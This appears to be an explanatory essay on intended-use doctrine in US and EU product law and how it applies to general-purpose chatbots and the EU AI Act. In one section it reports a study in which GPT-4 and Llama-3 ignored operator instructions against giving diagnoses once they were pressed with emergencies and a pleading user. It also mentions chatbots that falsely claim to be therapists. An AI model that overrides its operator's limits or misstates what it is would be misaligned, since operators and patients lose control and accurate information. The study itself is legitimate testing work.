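# Intended use in product regulation and its application to general-purpose AI

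## What intended use means in medical-device and product-safety law

Regulators use a product's intended use to decide whether it is a medical device and how strictly to regulate it. In United States law, intended use means the maker's objective intent, which regulators and courts infer from the maker's claims, its conduct and the circumstances of sale. European Union law has a similar concept called intended purpose, which is the use the maker specifies in its instructions, promotional material and technical documents. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adopted intended purpose to identify high-risk AI systems, and AI models with no single use have since made the concept harder to apply.

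### Why regulators ask about the maker's aim

A product's physical makeup rarely determines its legal category on its own. Silicone in a factory is an industrial material, but US prosecutors treated it as a medical product when a clinic operator injected it into people to enlarge their buttocks. In 1963, a federal court held that honey, ordinarily a food, was a drug when its seller advertised it as a cure for many diseases. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, cited both cases in the Federal Register (2021) when explaining the latest revision of its intended-use rules.

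Before a product goes on sale, there are no users to observe, so a regulator has only the product itself and the maker's account of what it is for. When a commenter on the 2021 rule proposed that the FDA wait and act against harmful products later, the agency replied that Congress created review before sale partly because later enforcement does not prevent the first injuries. Reviewers also need a stated use to evaluate, because a clinical study can test only whether a device does something specific, such as detecting a particular disease.

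A product's intended use determines whether device law applies and, if so, how much of it. The US has three risk classes. Most class I devices can be sold without prior review. Most class II devices need "clearance", for which the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market with the same intended use. Class III devices generally need approval based on clinical evidence. The EU has four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), also assigned according to intended purpose. For class IIa and above, an independent inspection body must assess the device before the maker can apply the CE mark, the maker's declaration that the product meets EU law. Intended use also determines what the instructions must cover. In the US, the eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* requires directions that let a layman use the device safely for the purposes its maker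 intends.

### The US test: objective intent

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, apparatus, machine, implant or similar article that meets one of three conditions: an official US drug compendium lists it; its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease; or its maker intends it to affect the structure or any function of the body. Products that work mainly through chemical action in the body or by being metabolized are not devices and are usually drugs. In 2016 Congress also excluded some software, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

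21 CFR 801.4, *Meaning of intended uses*, defines intended use as the "objective intent of the persons legally responsible for the labeling". Their expressions, including labels, advertisements and spoken statements, can show this intent, as can the product's design or composition and the circumstances of its distribution. Use of the product for a purpose that neither the label nor the advertising mentions can also be evidence of intent if the maker knows about it. Intent can change down the supply chain, and a distributor who sells a product for a new purpose must supply labelling for that purpose.

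"Objective" means that intent can be judged from the evidence without proving what the maker was thinking. When a man was tried for selling the active ingredients of Viagra and similar drugs online "for research only", the judge told jurors to ask what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information. They convicted him on every count. In another case, a manufacturer denied that its latex gloves were for medical procedures. The court pointed out that its only customer, the US government, bought them solely for medical use, and that the cornstarch in the warehouse was of a type used only with medical gloves. In a third case, people sold unlabelled balloons of laughing gas in the car park of a rock concert, and the judge thought the missing label might strengthen the case against them.

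For devices, the FDA gives the examples of a stent whose dimensions suit a use other than the stated one and a product with a name like "CardioCalm". It treats such facts as relevant to intended use but not necessarily decisive.

The 2021 amendment addressed a narrower concern, that a company could acquire new legal duties because of how doctors chose to use its device. For decades the regulation had ended with a sentence that, read literally, required a maker who knew of an unlabelled use to provide adequate labelling for it. The FDA proposed deleting the sentence in 2015. In 2017 it instead replaced the sentence with a broader formula about the "totality of the evidence", but industry petitioned against that version and it never took effect. The 2021 rule dropped the sentence and added that a firm's knowledge that health care providers prescribe or use its device in an unapproved way is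 not enough on its own to show that the firm intends that use. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021) judged the result a modest improvement.

The proviso is narrower than it seems. Commenters asked the FDA to remove the word "solely", and it refused, so a firm's knowledge can still count alongside other evidence. The proviso also covers only devices that the FDA has already authorised, or exempted from review, for at least one medical use, so a company whose product has no medical status cannot rely on it.

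### The EU test: the maker's own words, and then the function

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which replaced an older directive in 2021, covers products that the manufacturer intends for a specific medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Article 2(12) defines intended purpose as the use given in the manufacturer's data on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and other sales material or statements, or in the clinical evaluation. Osborne Clarke explains in *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) that the data must therefore meet two formal conditions, which are that they come from the manufacturer and that they appear in one of the listed places. The list does not include who the customers are, how the device is known to be used, or the circumstances of sale.

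The leading case on the maker's stated purpose is *Brain Products* (C-219/11), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2012. The Dutch company BioSemi sold ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles, to researchers in cognitive science. BioSemi stated on its website that the product was not for diagnosing or treating disease. A competitor, Brain Products, sold a similar CE-marked system for clinical use and argued that ActiveTwo needed a CE mark too because doctors could use it for diagnosis. The directive's wording gave the competitor some support, because one of the purposes it listed was the investigation of a physiological process, with no mention of medicine.

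The Court sided with BioSemi. According to Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012), the judges concluded that the law could not require certification of a product whose maker had not conceived it for medical purposes. They relied on the directive's title, its constant references to patients and its aim of easing trade. They also considered ordinary goods, mentioning the many kinds of sports equipment that measure how certain organs function, according to a rough translation published by the treadmill maker h/p/cosmos (2018).

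*Brain Products* therefore rests almost entirely on the manufacturer's purpose. William Fry's *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices* records that Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the Court, thought objective factors alone could not decide whether a product is a medical device, because companies would then be unable to market products for research. He added the caveat that a product which by its very nature serves only medical purposes is a medical device whatever its maker calls it. The Court did not adopt this caveat or address the case of a maker who labels a product as non-medical and then sells it to a hospital for medical use.

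Five years later, in *Snitem* (C-329/16), the makers wanted their software to count as a medical device. Philips France and a trade association, Snitem, challenged a French decree that required national certification of software for prescribing drugs. If the software was already a CE-marked medical device, France could not impose this additional requirement. Minssen, Mimler and Mak describe the case as the Court's first on stand-alone software as a medical device.

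In *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated the principle from *Brain Products* that use in a medical setting is not enough to make a product a medical device, and that the purpose defined by the manufacturer must be specifically medical. But the court classified software by what it did. A program that compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering, and detects dangerous interactions or excessive doses, is a device, but one that only stores and transmits records is not, nor is one that tells the doctor the generic name of a drug. Software can be a device even though it never touches the body. If a product contains both medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones need the CE mark.

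In July 2026 the Court made function, which it had already been considering, a separate requirement. *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24) concerned blank identification wristbands for patients. In its promotional material, the manufacturer cited statistics on medical errors and said that wristbands help staff give the right drug to the right patient. The Court treated this as background to a sale, not as a description of a medical use. It added that the bands could not by themselves perform any medical function, since a name badge would identify a patient equally well. According to Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device* and Sidley, the judgment requires both a medical purpose in the manufacturer's data and an objective capacity to serve that purpose.

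Because both conditions must hold, the second excludes products whose makers claim too much, but it does not obviously bring in products whose makers state no medical purpose. Osborne Clarke warns that deleting medical language will not take a product outside the Regulation if it otherwise meets the definition. This warning is hard to reconcile with a test that requires both conditions, unless the maker's other materials still reveal a medical purpose or a court eventually adopts Mengozzi's caveat.

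The two systems differ mainly in what evidence can establish a product's purpose. An American court may consider anything relevant, including who bought the product and what the seller knew about how they used it. A European court starts from what the manufacturer has stated in a limited set of materials, then checks that against what the product does.

### Other uses, misuse and capability

Actual use is what people do with a product. In the US it can be evidence of the maker's intent, while in the EU it does not by itself change the intended purpose.

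Off-label use is use of an authorised medical product for something its authorisation does not cover. American doctors may generally use products off-label on their own judgment, and Congress has written that freedom into the statute for devices. The restrictions apply to the company, which may create a new intended use that needs its own authorisation if it promotes the off-label use. The FDA does not treat a company's safety warnings to doctors as evidence that it intends an off-label use of a drug if the warnings are meant to reduce the risk to patients who receive the drug that way.

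Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour, such as standing on the top step of a ladder. Such misuse does not change a product's legal category, but the maker must still plan for it. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which covers most consumer goods, a product must be safe under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. Makers of medical devices must also assess the risks of foreseeable misuse.

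Bare capability is what a product could be used for. Brain Products based its case on capability and lost. In the US, capability matters mostly through the product's design. The FDA may leave unreviewed a software function that the maker has locked, but the maker needs any required authorisation before unlocking it.

### One heart-rate program under both systems

Suppose a company sells software that reads the pulse from a watch, measures the time between beats and flags uneven patterns. At first the company presents these flags as a sign that a runner needs rest. In the US the software fits the exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software. In the EU it resembles the sports equipment in *Brain Products*, and a recital of the Medical Device Regulation places lifestyle and well-being software outside the definition of a medical device.

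The company then changes one line of its advertising to say that the program detects irregular heartbeats that may indicate atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. The code is the same, but the program is now a medical device in both the US and the EU. The FDA put software of this kind in class II in 2018, when it authorised Apple's irregular-rhythm notification. In the EU, software that informs diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa, so the company needs an outside assessment and clinical evidence that the detection works.

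Cases between the two advertisements are harder. No court has ruled on this example, so the entries below apply the general rules to a program that the company still labels as a fitness product.

| New fact | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The product's name hints at heart disease | Evidence of medical intent | Counts if buyers would read it as describing the use |
| Engineers tuned the program on recordings from heart patients | Design evidence of medical intent | Supports a medical function, but not a stated purpose |
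| The company learns that cardiologists use it on patients | Relevant evidence; the 2021 proviso gives no protection, because the program has no medical authorisation | No change by itself |
| The company sells it mainly to heart clinics | Strong evidence, as with the latex gloves | Unsettled since *Brain Products*, unless the sales material describes a medical use |

### Can makers write their way out?

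An old objection to regulating by intended use is that it lets companies choose their own regulator. Two firms can sell nearly the same machine, and the one that disclaims medical use avoids the cost of certification. Brain Products made roughly this complaint about BioSemi.

American law has a stronger answer to makers who disguise a product's intended use. The FDA argues that if only promotional claims counted, makers could escape regulation by leaving them out or by printing false ones such as "not for human use". Courts have largely agreed. One court treated "incense" labelled "not for drug use" as a drug because the overall circumstances showed that the vendor meant it as a cocaine substitute. In another case, a man imported a cough-suppressant ingredient and sold it for recreational use, and five of his customers died in four months. Prosecutors could not use the drug-control statute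 because the ingredient was not a controlled substance, but they won a conviction under the law that the FDA enforces.

Some in industry still argue that "intended" should mean "claimed in the marketplace". Four dissenting Supreme Court justices rejected that reading in 2000, but the majority did not decide the question.

European law addresses this more narrowly. Sales materials and statements count as evidence of intended use, as labels do, so a company cannot disclaim medical use on the box while promising a diagnosis in the brochure. Conduct that isn't reflected in the manufacturer's materials is much harder to regulate. Commercial pressure partly makes up for this, since a firm that wants hospitals to buy a diagnostic tool will eventually have to tell them that it is one.

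The many American cases also offer little guidance on products with several legitimate uses, because most involve sellers who lied about one obvious use. Some commenters told the FDA that treating design as evidence would discourage companies from building products with multiple uses. The FDA disagreed and gave the example of the locked software function. But locking a function works only when the medical use is a separate feature that the maker can switch off. Medical and ordinary uses run through the same open function in the heart-rate program and, on a far larger scale, in a chatbot that will answer almost any question.

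## When a general-purpose chatbot gives medical advice

Suppose a company sells a chatbot for general use, including drafting letters, writing code and planning meals, with a notice under each answer that the chatbot is not a doctor. A woman types that her pulse has been racing and uneven for two days, lists her age and medicines, and asks what is wrong. The chatbot answers that she probably has atrial fibrillation and should stop taking one of the medicines. The heart-rate program in the previous section became a medical device when its maker advertised that it could detect signs of this condition, but the chatbot's maker has advertised no such ability.

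### What the maker wrote and what the chatbot did

Under US law, the FDA would have to show that the company intends the chatbot for diagnosis, using the kinds of evidence listed in 21 CFR 801.4. The diagnosis alone is not enough, because it shows only what the chatbot can do. The company's own statements are the first evidence to consider. The notice and the lack of medical advertising support the company's case, while a campaign inviting customers to upload their blood tests would badly weaken it.

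A chatbot's disclaimer carries less weight than it seems to, because American courts have disregarded labels such as "not for drug use" when the circumstances of sale contradicted them. But the customers in those cases had one obvious purpose, while most of a chatbot's customers want help with something other than their health, so the circumstances of sale are much weaker evidence of intended use.

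The chatbot's behaviour is evidence of what the company designed it to do. If engineers tuned it on clinical cases, or built it to question users about their symptoms, the FDA could argue that the company meant it to diagnose. The company's knowledge of how people use the chatbot also counts because the chatbot, like the heart-rate program, falls outside the 2021 proviso. That knowledge would be hard to deny, given findings like those of a study cited by MedTech Dive, in which nearly a quarter of people who use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, reported using one for mental health.

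Chatbots can also generate claims about themselves. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The same claim in a company's brochure would be strong evidence of intent. It is less clear whether a chatbot's output expresses the company's intent, but a company that learned of such claims and let them continue would be in a weaker position.

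The answer is firmer under European law, and it depends mostly on what the manufacturer says about the product. The chatbot takes a patient's details and returns an analysis specific to her, much like the prescribing software in *Snitem*. But since *Diagramm Halbach*, software with a medical function is not a medical device unless its manufacturer states a medical purpose, and this manufacturer has stated none. Advocate General Mengozzi's caveat would not change the result, because a chatbot has many non-medical uses.

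In practice, the FDA does not regulate general chatbots. The agency wrote in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisers, that developers do not generally intend foundation models, the broad models on which other companies build products, as medical devices.

### Two exemptions that depend on the user and the purpose

If the FDA did establish medical intent, the company could still try to use one of two exclusions in the statute. The FDA updated its guidance on both in January 2026.

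The general-wellness exclusion is the healthy-lifestyle rule that covered the heart-rate program while its maker advertised it to runners. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, relied on similar reasoning in 2024 when it added a generative AI feature that gives customers personalised wellness recommendations and said the feature needed no submission to the FDA. According to MedTech Dive, the agency has since loosened some of the limits on what counts as wellness. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) reports that most commercially available mental-health apps are sold as consumer wellness products, without FDA review. The chatbot's answer to the woman falls outside the exclusion, however, because it names a disease and changes her treatment.

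The clinical-decision-support exclusion covers some software that advises health care professionals. Its four criteria concern the software's input data, its output data, the content of its recommendations and the user's ability to review the reasons for them. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, highlights two considerations in the January guidance: whether the maker intends the software to support a professional's judgment without replacing or directing it, and whether the professional can independently check the basis for a recommendation.

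The FDA has indicated that decision support for patients and caregivers counts as a device, so the intended user is part of the intended use. Software that suggested atrial fibrillation to a cardiologist and explained its reasons might qualify for the exclusion for professionals, but the same text shown to a patient would not. A general-purpose chatbot serves both professionals and patients, and its maker usually cannot tell which one is using it.

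### Whether instructions can keep a chatbot within limits

A maker might try to avoid regulation by instructing the model to produce only output that isn't regulated as a medical device. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested this approach in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, using May and October 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3.

The researchers first told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it. It therefore had to support a professional's judgment without directing it, and a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction would break the rules, especially in an emergency. They then asked about preventive care for an imaginary patient, followed by one of five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they sent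 a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran each scenario five times, and repeated the procedure with 48 examples from FDA guidance added to the instructions.

| Request | GPT-4: device-like answers | Llama-3: device-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency, with or without the 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, rules only | 80% | 36% |
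| Intern's plea, rules and 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The models followed the instructions on routine questions, though Llama-3 sometimes began a device-like answer and then replaced it with a refusal. In emergencies they broke the instructions, mostly without needing the intern's plea. Adding examples did not lower the overall rate of device-like answers in emergencies, and after the plea Llama-3 broke the rules more often with the examples than without them. Each figure is based on only 25 answers, so small differences mean little, but GPT-4's rate of 100 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance.

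Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That judgment is generous, because in their list of selected recommendations Llama-3 suggested aspirin for a severe allergic reaction and for an opioid overdose, neither of which aspirin treats.

The experiment measured whether answers resembled the output of a regulated device. It did not show that either model was a device, because neither company intended its model for this task, as the researchers acknowledge. They also tried only two ways of wording the instructions and did not test the models in a real clinic. Newer models have since replaced both, so the 2024 percentages do not measure current chatbots. Whatever the exact figures, the practical problem for regulators is that a maker who writes a limit into a model's instructions still has to prove that the model stays within it.

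### Validating a product that accepts any question

An ordinary diagnostic device has a defined input, such as a chest X-ray, and a defined output, such as a flag for a collapsed lung, so a study can compare its flags with the right answers. No study can cover everything a person might type into a chatbot, and the same question can produce different answers on different days. The FDA wrote in its 2024 briefing that if nobody knows the limits of a device's output, it is difficult to confirm the bounds of its intended use, and that without those bounds the agency may struggle to decide how risky the device is and which rules apply.

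In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on the problem, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to its web page, the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

The paper's framework ranks risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from offering information, through directing someone to act, to acting alone. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports the agency's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, but telling someone whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department ranks high, even though the software provides only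 information. Among systems that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA considers how directive advice is, as a matter of degree, and judges this by the advice's substance. According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. The agency is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk, since patients are less able to spot a mistake. It would assess whole conversations because a chat can begin with general facts and drift into telling someone what to do.

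The advice to the woman with the racing pulse would rank high on these axes because it directs her to change her medication, and a wrong answer could injure her. The notice would do little to lower that ranking. But the framework applies only to devices, and the notice is one of the company's best pieces of evidence that the chatbot is not a device.

For review before sale, the FDA borrows from the way the medical profession assesses doctors. Examiners do not test a doctor on every possible patient, so the agency proposes to sample a device's competence in two stages:

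- **Benchmarking** would test the device outside the clinic on up to ten elements, chosen according to its intended use and risk. They include clinical knowledge, dose calculations, recognising emergencies and performance across different groups of patients. One element covers staying within scope when users try to manipulate the device or a long conversation wanders. Refusing too much also counts as a failure.
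- **Clinical confirmation** would then check the device against real or realistic cases. The options run from past patient records, through "shadow" operation in which clinicians never see the output, to a prospective study, which the FDA would not always require.

Benchmarks have their own weaknesses. A model may have seen a public test during training, top scores may cluster so closely that the test no longer separates good models from mediocre ones, and the questions may not resemble real patients. The larger change is that a competency assessment would support a general inference about how a device will handle untested questions, whereas a conventional study shows that it performs its stated use. Weissman and colleagues had suggested something similar, an authorisation for "generalized" decision support that would not be tied to particular conditions, but said nobody knows the best way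 to assess the safety and effectiveness of such a broad product.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which has a commercial interest in cheaper review, argues that a study before sale tests one fixed version of a product, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. But monitoring detects a failure only after the product has reached patients. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, welcomed the focus on monitoring but told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

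### The finished device and the model inside it

Under the paper's approach, a manufacturer would have to test the device as customers will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". This keeps responsibility with the company that states the medical use, but that company still depends on the model's supplier, whose updates could change how the device behaves. The FDA therefore asks how manufacturers should detect such updates, and suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for manufacturers to cite. The agency concedes that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information.

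The arrangement suits a start-up that builds a symptom checker on someone else's model, but it works less well when the model's developer sells its own general chatbot. The start-up would need authorisation for an answer that the developer's chatbot could give without review, possibly using the same model.

The FDA's discussion paper does not resolve that difference. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency acknowledges some generative AI in health care may fall outside its oversight, but that the agency does not explain which features make software a device. Covington adds that the paper leaves open how much evidence each level of risk would require and how the two axes relate to the three existing device classes.

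### Has the FDA already authorised one?

In June 2026, the start-up UpDoc announced that it had the first FDA clearance for medical software that uses language models to interact with patients, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. But after the discussion paper appeared, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device.

The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 as a class II device, in the category of drug-dose calculators. A doctor enters a treatment plan for a patient with type 2 diabetes, including the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports blood-sugar readings, meals and symptoms by typing or talking to the app, which returns the next dose under the doctor's plan. d-Nav, the product UpDoc used for comparison, did much the same through a keypad.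 UpDoc submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests, but no clinical study.

The clearance letter, its summary and FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* refer to voice and chat interfaces but don't mention a language model. The decision summary requires that later changes preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose.

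That design may explain the conflict. In its 2024 briefing, the FDA defined a generative AI device as one in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality, so the agency may not count a device whose model only collects readings and relays instructions. The FDA's clearance documents do not include this explanation or confirm UpDoc's claim to be first.

UpDoc also shows how a company can give a conversational product a definite intended use. The software does not interpret symptoms, and if a patient reports one that the doctor's plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The company made the product reviewable by keeping the medical decision out of the open-ended part of the software. A general-purpose chatbot cannot do this without giving up much of what its customers pay for.

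### Should function decide?

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include developers of foundation models, supported the two axes but asked the FDA not to extend the word "device" to software outside the statutory definition. It warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products and discourage investment. Groups representing health care providers were more concerned with who is responsible for errors. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that these groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their tools because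 the companies are best placed to evaluate them.

Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Participants at a workshop held by the UK's device regulator in February 2026 tended toward a similar view. After considering two cases, involving the companies TORTUS and Numan, they thought disclaimers were insufficient and wanted a product's function to decide its regulatory status. The workshop report is not the regulator's policy.

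Their case is strong on risk, since a bad instruction about heart medicine is equally dangerous from a symptom checker and from a general assistant. The present test also gives companies a poor incentive. A developer that works with doctors to make its chatbot's medical answers safer creates design evidence of medical intent, which it could avoid by ignoring the subject and printing a notice.

But a test based on function alone would cover far too much. Weissman and colleagues counted telling users to give naloxone for an opioid overdose and to prepare for CPR as device-like, though both are standard advice for any bystander. A rule that made every source of such advice a medical device could reach search engines and first-aid apps. If chatbot makers needed certification for every condition a user might mention, they could block health questions instead, and people who use chatbots because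 they cannot easily see a doctor would lose the most.

*Snitem* suggests a narrower rule, under which software that analyses a particular patient's data is a device and software that supplies general information is not. An explanation of atrial fibrillation would stay unregulated, but the diagnosis given to the woman would be regulated. This is the most defensible version of a function test, but it is hard to apply to a chatbot. The Court's distinction between medical and non-medical modules does not help, because a chatbot uses the same model for both the explanation and the diagnosis, often in the same conversation. Its maker would have to certify the whole product or build a safeguard against diagnosis that works better than the instructions given to GPT-4 and Llama-3.

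US regulators could move some way in this direction by giving more weight to what a chatbot does as evidence of what its maker intends. They could not drop intent altogether without an act of Congress, because the statutory definition of a device depends on intent unless an official compendium lists the product.

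## How the EU AI Act adopted intended purpose and why it added rules for models

The FDA must apply a device definition that Congress wrote long before chatbots existed. The European Union wrote the AI Act when general-purpose models were already on sale, so it could have chosen a different test. It chose intended purpose, and its lawmakers then spent two years arguing over how to treat models that have no intended purpose.

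### Two routes to high-risk status

Most of the Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends first on what the provider says it is for. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends the system, "including the specific context and conditions of use" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation are the evidence of that purpose.

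The Act's definition of intended purpose closely follows the one for medical devices, except that it refers to technical documentation instead of the clinical evaluation. A provider with vague advertising could therefore reveal a purpose in its technical documentation. But the Act requires this documentation mainly from providers of high-risk systems, so a company that thinks its product is not high-risk may never write it.

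Article 6 sets out two routes into the category. The first, according to the European Commission, covers AI systems that are products regulated by the safety laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products, if the product needs assessment by an outside body. The Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws. If the heart-rate program described earlier uses AI, the advertisement that turned it into a medical device also makes it a high-risk AI system.

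The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, gave intended purpose more weight on this route. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. But a component whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies as a safety component, even if its provider describes it as a convenience feature.

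The second route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, credit, policing and migration. The entries are defined by purpose, regardless of the technology used.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, and its website tells employers to use the ranking to decide whom to interview. That description makes the tool high-risk under Annex III. The Commission's first draft of the annex listed recruitment, including the screening of applications, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that employment is still on the list. If the company sold the same code to sort customer complaints by topic, Annex III would not cover it. The Act lets a provider document why a listed system poses no significant risk, but that is hard to show for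 software that influences who gets a job.

The stated purpose then determines what the company must do. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, go through the draft requirements and find purpose in almost all of them:

- The company's data must suit the people whom the tool will assess, so records of office workers in another country may not do.
- It must test the tool against measures and thresholds that it has set in advance and that suit hiring. One might be the difference in shortlisting rates between equally qualified men and women. Amazon abandoned a screening tool that filtered out CVs containing the word "woman".
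- It must design the tool so that a recruiter can oversee it, and warn recruiters about the habit of accepting a computer's ranking without thinking.
- Its risk assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, for example by an employer who uses the warehouse tool to choose managers.

The company also prepares the technical documentation and keeps logs. It then checks its own compliance, because outside bodies currently assess only the biometric systems on the Annex III list. The employer has lighter duties because it is a "deployer", meaning it uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes.

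The company can do all of this because it decided at the start that the tool was for warehouse applicants. Boine and Rolnick compare the arrangement to the rules for geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer knows whether its fabric will go under a road or into a dam, and it follows a different technical standard for each.

### The argument that general-purpose models escape

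OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the Act. Customers could adapt it to many tasks, and OpenAI had not built it for any one of them. Boine and Rolnick argue that a law organised around purposes could not deal with such a product. Their argument has four steps:

1. The Act's duties follow from a purpose that the provider specifies.
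2. A general-purpose model has no such purpose.
3. Its developer therefore escapes the duties.
4. The firm that later gives the model a purpose takes on the duties, but lacks the knowledge and access to meet them.

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the Act sorts applications by risk, and that a technology that by definition has no specific purpose is hard to place in any of its categories.

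The last step matters most in practice. To comply, a small recruitment firm that built its ranking tool on another company's model would have to find out whether the model's training data represented its applicants and write technical documentation for a model it did not make. Boine and Rolnick thought the firm would usually have to retrain the model as well. They expected some users to ignore the rules and others to avoid general-purpose models for high-risk work. They doubted that local public bodies, which they saw as the main users of high-risk systems, could afford to comply.

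The developer could not solve this by complying in advance, because the requirements are written for companies that choose a purpose and then design a system for it. The developer of a general-purpose model builds it before anyone has chosen the job or the applicants.

### The industry's reply

In September 2022 ten industry associations, led by the software trade group BSA (2022), urged EU lawmakers to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. They said including it would overturn the risk-based approach, impose "virtually impossible" and retroactive duties on low-risk tools, harm open-source development and slow the adoption of AI. A later industry statement, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), said more directly that the Act regulates uses according to their risk, whatever the technology.

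The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that duties follow from purpose, which the industry regards as the Act's main virtue. Legal duties do mostly follow from purpose, but a component can be high-risk because its failure would be dangerous, and the final Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic content whatever its purpose.

Both sides also accept that a general-purpose model has no intended purpose. This is true of the model itself almost by definition, because Article 3(12) applies to AI systems and a model is only a component until someone builds a product around it. It is less clearly true of a finished chatbot, which comes with instructions and advertising.

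The real disagreement is over whether the developer should be free of duties. For the ranking tool, the industry has the better case. Whether a model treats women unfairly when they apply for warehouse work depends on the job, the applicants and how recruiters use the scores, so nobody can measure it before someone has chosen a job. Boine and Rolnick effectively concede this when they say a model developer could not meet the high-risk requirements.

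The industry's case is much weaker for harms that do not depend on a listed use. Boine and Rolnick mention researchers who repurposed a drug-discovery model and obtained 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, and a radio host whom ChatGPT falsely accused of embezzlement. Neither example involves a use on the 2021 list. Every product built on a model may also inherit its security flaws, and a law that regulates only uses would have hundreds of firms searching for flaws that only the developer can fix.

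The claim that downstream firms cannot comply is partly right. The recruitment firm can run its finished tool on past applications and compare the results for men and women without seeing the training data. But it cannot describe that data or change how the developer trained the model. A law can partly solve this by requiring the developer to share information with the firm, which is much less demanding than treating every model as high-risk.

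### How the drafts changed

Lawmakers tried several of these positions before settling on one. Boine and Rolnick traced the drafts up to June 2023, and Gstrein and colleagues covered the final negotiations.

| Version | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No specific rules |
| Council draft, November 2021 | No intended purpose, so no duties; whoever puts the system to a high-risk use becomes its provider |
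| Council draft, May 2022 | Most high-risk duties for developers whose systems might serve high-risk uses, unless their instructions exclude all such uses |
| Council position, late 2022 | Some high-risk duties, but only after a later legal act explains how they apply |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Separate duties for developers of "foundation models", whatever the use |
| Final Act, 2024 | A separate chapter for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable |

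The high-risk rules in the May 2022 draft would have been easy to avoid because the list of high-risk uses was short and specific. Boine and Rolnick expected developers to exclude those uses in their terms. Industry groups asked negotiators to let developers keep the option of prohibiting high-risk uses, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

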